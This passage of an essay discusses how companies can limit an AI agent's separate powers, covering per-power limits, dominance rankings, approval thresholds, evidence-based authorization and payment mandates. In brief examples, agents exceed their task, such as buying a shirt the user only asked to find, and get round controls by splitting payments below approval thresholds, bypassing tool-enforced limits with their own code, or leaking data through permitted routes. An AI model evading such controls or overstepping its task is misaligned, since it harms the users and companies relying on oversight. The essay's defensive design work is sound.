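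A decision also doesn't prove that its implied weight is correct. Broome notes that a rational person can choose between two options without thinking that either is better. The first team's rota shows how the team spent its time on small deletions. It isn't evidence that losing one record is as bad as losing 50 cents. There is even less reason to infer that losing all 40,000 is as bad as losing $20,000, because a company that has lost its whole database may be unable to trade.

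Confidences and rights limit the reply in another way. Cho and Warner (2016), in *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, argue that those who believe in incommensurability have failed to persuade courts mainly because they overlook that it comes in two kinds. In the familiar kind there is no suitable metric, while in the other a commitment rules out the comparison even where a metric is available. For example, a doctor's promise to keep a patient's secret includes a promise not to weigh the secret against offers for it.

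A company must decide how many hours of paid work to spend on preventing accidental leaks of medical records. The argument from unavoidable trade-offs applies to that decision, but not to whether the company's agent may disclose a record on purpose. The company can prohibit deliberate disclosure without setting a price at which it would be allowed.

People can also exploit explicit weights, as banks did with fixed risk weights. Hidden weights are harder to exploit, but only because nobody knows what they are, including the people responsible for the agents. On balance, it is better to state the weights, as long as the company also keeps the separate figures that went into the total. Without those figures, a critic could see that a record counts for 50 cents but not which customers' records the agent can delete, or whether anyone could restore them.

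## How can limits be set without a common unit?

A company that keeps a separate figure for each power can make many decisions from those figures alone. Payment software with a $500 limit can reject a $600 payment without knowing what a customer record is worth. A manager can require a backup before any deletion, or check whether an agent's payment limit has grown since last month, without converting dollars into records. The company has to weigh one power against another only when it needs to decide how much more of one makes up for less of the other.

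### A limit for each power

A profile lists an agent's powers separately, each with its own limit in its own unit. An invented company might use these levels:

| Level | Paying money | Deleting data | Sending messages | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $100 a day | up to 100 records a day | up to 5 outside recipients a day | 1 machine |
| 2 | up to $1,000 a day | up to 1,000 records a day | up to 50 outside recipients a day | up to 5 machines |
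| 3 | up to $5,000 a day | up to 40,000 records a day | any number | any number |

In version A, the office agent has level 3 for paying and deleting, and level 1 for sending and running code. Version B has the same profile because its code also runs on one machine, but that machine stores the credentials for the other three powers. The number of machines does not show this difference, so the last column should also list which credentials a program on those machines could use.

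It also matters where the company enforces each limit. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If the payment system itself enforces the $5,000 limit, the limit applies to both the agent's payment tool and any program the agent writes. If only the tool enforces it, code running in version B can bypass it.

### Rankings that hold under any weights

Suppose three other agents have these profiles:

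| Profile | Paying | Deleting | Sending | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Profile C is at least as high as A and B in every column and higher in at least one, so it "dominates" both. This is the earlier ranking by inclusion, applied to amounts. To see that no choice of weights can reverse it, let *w* be the weight of one level in each column and subtract the weighted totals:

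C − A = 2*w*(deleting) + *w*(running code)

C − B = 2*w*(paying) + *w*(running code)

A − B = 2*w*(paying) − 2*w*(deleting)

The first two differences are positive for any positive weights. The third is positive only if a level of paying weighs more than a level of deleting, so the ranking of A and B depends on a judgement that the profiles don't contain.

Dominance becomes rarer as profiles get longer. If two profiles had four entries each, with random levels and no ties, the chance that one dominated the other would be one in eight. Dominance may be more common among real profiles, because a company that trusts an agent with more of one power may also trust it with more of another, but many pairs will still go unranked.

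### Reporting a range of weights

A company can publish the weights under which a ranking holds instead of choosing one set. For A and B, it would report that A ranks higher if paying weighs more than deleting. If it then lowered B's deletion level from 3 to 2, A's weighted score minus B's would become 2*w*(paying) − *w*(deleting), so A would rank higher as long as deleting weighs less than twice as much as paying. One manager may think deleting weighs half as much as paying and another one and a half times as much, but both would put A first.

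Turning the range into a percentage means treating every weighting as equally plausible. In the second case, A ranks higher under two thirds of all possible weightings, but a company that cares mostly about its records has no reason to consider them all equally plausible.

A range of weights also depends on how the levels are numbered. Adding the level numbers treats the steps between levels as equal, although for deletion the first step is 900 records and the second is 39,000. If the company numbered the top deletion level 10 instead of 3, A would rank above the original B only if paying weighed more than four and a half times as much as deleting. C would still dominate both, because the new number keeps the levels in the same order.

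Comparing the amounts themselves avoids assigning arbitrary numbers to levels. Profile A allows $4,900 a day more in payments than B, and B allows 39,900 more deletions, so A ranks higher if deleting one record counts as less than about 12 cents in payments. This still assumes that losing 40,000 records is 40,000 times as bad as losing one, and that each power adds the same amount whatever else the agent can do. Dominance needs neither assumption, but it does assume that having more of a power never makes an agent less powerful overall.

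### Hard thresholds

A company can also require a person's approval for any action that nobody can undo. This rule needs only a yes-or-no answer about each action. OpenAI suggests a related check, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A company can record the largest effect for each power separately, so that it doesn't have to compare payments with deletions.

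Hard thresholds don't allow trade-offs. If an agent with a $5,000 payment limit receives a supplier's bill for $5,001, it can't give up its deletion allowance in exchange for a higher payment limit, even if it never deletes anything.

Thresholds can also require a lot of approvals. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, Claude classed about 8,000 as irreversible. At two minutes each, a person would need about 267 hours to approve them, and a tired reviewer may start accepting everything. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools, where the threshold gives no protection.

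An agent can easily get around a threshold for single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If payments of $500 or more need approval, it can make ten payments of $499 without any. A limit on the daily total prevents this, and because both limits are in dollars, it requires no conversion between different kinds of power.

Gaps between different powers are harder to close. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person approves every reply, the agent has still read sensitive records, and the information could leave by another permitted route. An agent that can run commands and connect to any outside address may be able to bypass the limits on its other tools. A company can forbid particular combinations of powers, as Meta's Rule of Two does. OpenAI recommends testing powers together as well as alone to find the dangerous combinations.

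### Limits that change with the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a profile of an agent's authority with eleven entries. They include the permitted actions, resources and computing environments, the maximum value, the degree of autonomy, the expiry time, the right to delegate and the need for human approval. Shajari treats profiles as only partially ordered, so a change that tightens some entries and loosens others neither increases nor decreases authority. Among random profiles without ties, only about one pair in a thousand could be ranked.

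The agent's owner sets a ceiling for each entry, and software calculates the current limits below that ceiling, using evidence that still applies. For instance, a company may have tested a trading agent only in calm markets. When prices become volatile, the test results are still accurate for calm markets, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone.

Shajari built a prototype for simulated trading. In one test, the ceiling was $30,000 an order and the company's policy allowed $10,000. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the earlier evaluation, the software cut the limit to $1,000, removed access to live trading and let the agent only propose orders. It restored the agent's earlier authority when conditions returned to normal. Reducing the agent's authority required no weights for comparing different kinds of power, because every limit that changed became stricter.

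A second test applied two policies to the same facts. After the market changed, the cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading, while the other allowed orders of up to $5,000 and kept live trading. With separate entries, a company doesn't have to set an exchange rate between powers, but it still has to choose each limit, which the evidence alone doesn't determine.

The software also rejected an order it had authorised before the limits fell, so an old approval didn't stay valid after the conditions that justified it had changed. These tests show that the prototype applied its rules correctly in one simulated setting with a simulated broker, but they don't measure whether the method prevents harm in a working company.

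An action can stay within every limit and still fall outside the agent's task. In one of Shajari's examples, an $8,000 order fits a $10,000 limit but has to wait for its own compliance check. The invoice agent's subscription renewal was within its payment limits but outside its task. OpenAI therefore wants companies to set an enforced limit, the required approval and a way to recover for each kind of consequential action. It also prefers temporary permissions to permanent increases. Its guide reports no measurements of how well this works.

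### Payment mandates

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let shopping agents prove what their users have authorised. The proof is a "mandate", a digitally signed record that other companies' software can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, from the payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Users can either approve the final purchase themselves or sign limits in advance and let the agent complete it alone.

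AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of sellers, a range of dates and a number of repeat purchases. Suppose a user allows up to $100 per purchase, $1,000 in total and one purchase a month for a year. Ten $100 purchases use up the budget, so an eleventh would fail even though two months remain. A purchase has to pass every check, so a low price can't make up for an unapproved seller.

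Some requests don't fit into such limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but "close" is open to interpretation. Sellers who are unsure whether they can meet a request can require the user to return and confirm it.

Separate limits can also add up to more than anyone intended. If an agent may pay each of five suppliers up to $1,000, adding a sixth raises the most it can pay from $5,000 to $6,000, although nobody has changed an approved amount. The payments company Dakota therefore requires, in its rules for agents, an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

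Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (August 2026) describes a problem that limits alone don't solve. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The retailer accepted the order because the agent had a valid access token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier.

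The article proposes sending a small profile with the task: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and don't pass purchasing power to another agent. The retailer would check the profile before completing a sale. AP2 already provides part of this, since its mandates can show the limits the user approved. But as Stuff reports, AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss from a disputed purchase or how long companies must keep the evidence. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorised.

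There is little evidence yet of how well mandates work in practice. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. It concluded from its own test system that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

### Delegation in organisations

Organisations already give their staff different powers without putting them on one scale. At Stanford University, the board of trustees delegates the running of the university to the president and certain academic matters to the faculty. Departments separately grant authority to approve spending, for a particular project or part of the organisation and up to a set dollar amount. The dollar limits apply only to spending, so nobody has to express authority over academic matters in dollars.

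Stanford also divides financial tasks so that the same person doesn't approve a purchase, receive the goods, record the transaction and check the accounts. This limits dangerous combinations of powers without scoring them. A company could likewise have one agent prepare payments and another approve them. But two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so a person or a fixed rule may be a better second check.

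Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. Stanford's system revokes financial authority when an employee leaves but might not when someone changes jobs within the university, so departments have to review who holds that authority periodically. An agent needs a similar review when it moves to a new task or gets a new model. The university acknowledges that controls cost money and cause delays, but its guidance gives no figures for how many errors or frauds they prevent.

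### Decisions that still need a comparison

A company with one safety budget has to divide it between an agent's different powers. Suppose it can afford either a second check on payments, which would prevent $6,000 of wrong payments a year, or a backup service, which would save 300 records a year. The backup is the better choice if a record is worth more than $20. If everyone values a record above $25, they can choose the backup without agreeing on an exact value. If their estimates run from $5 to $50, they have to settle the disagreement or let someone decide. A single limit on an agent's total power raises the same difficulty.

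A company choosing between two agents may have to compare them even when neither profile dominates. Suppose the agent with profile A corrects billing errors by refunding customers, and the agent with profile B does so by deleting duplicate orders. The company should first check whether either could work with lower limits. Levels of 1, 1, 2 and 1 would be no higher than A or B in any column, so an agent that could do the job within them would be the safer choice. If the refunds need level 3 for paying and the deletions need level 3 for deleting, the company has to decide which risk it would rather take.

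An insurer has to put a dollar price on the risk from each power. It can set a separate coverage limit for each one, but the customer pays the sum of the premiums. If the insurer charges $200 to cover wrong payments and $600 to cover wrong deletions, it has priced the second risk at three times the first. A backup could change that ratio, as it could change expected loss, without changing what the agent can delete.
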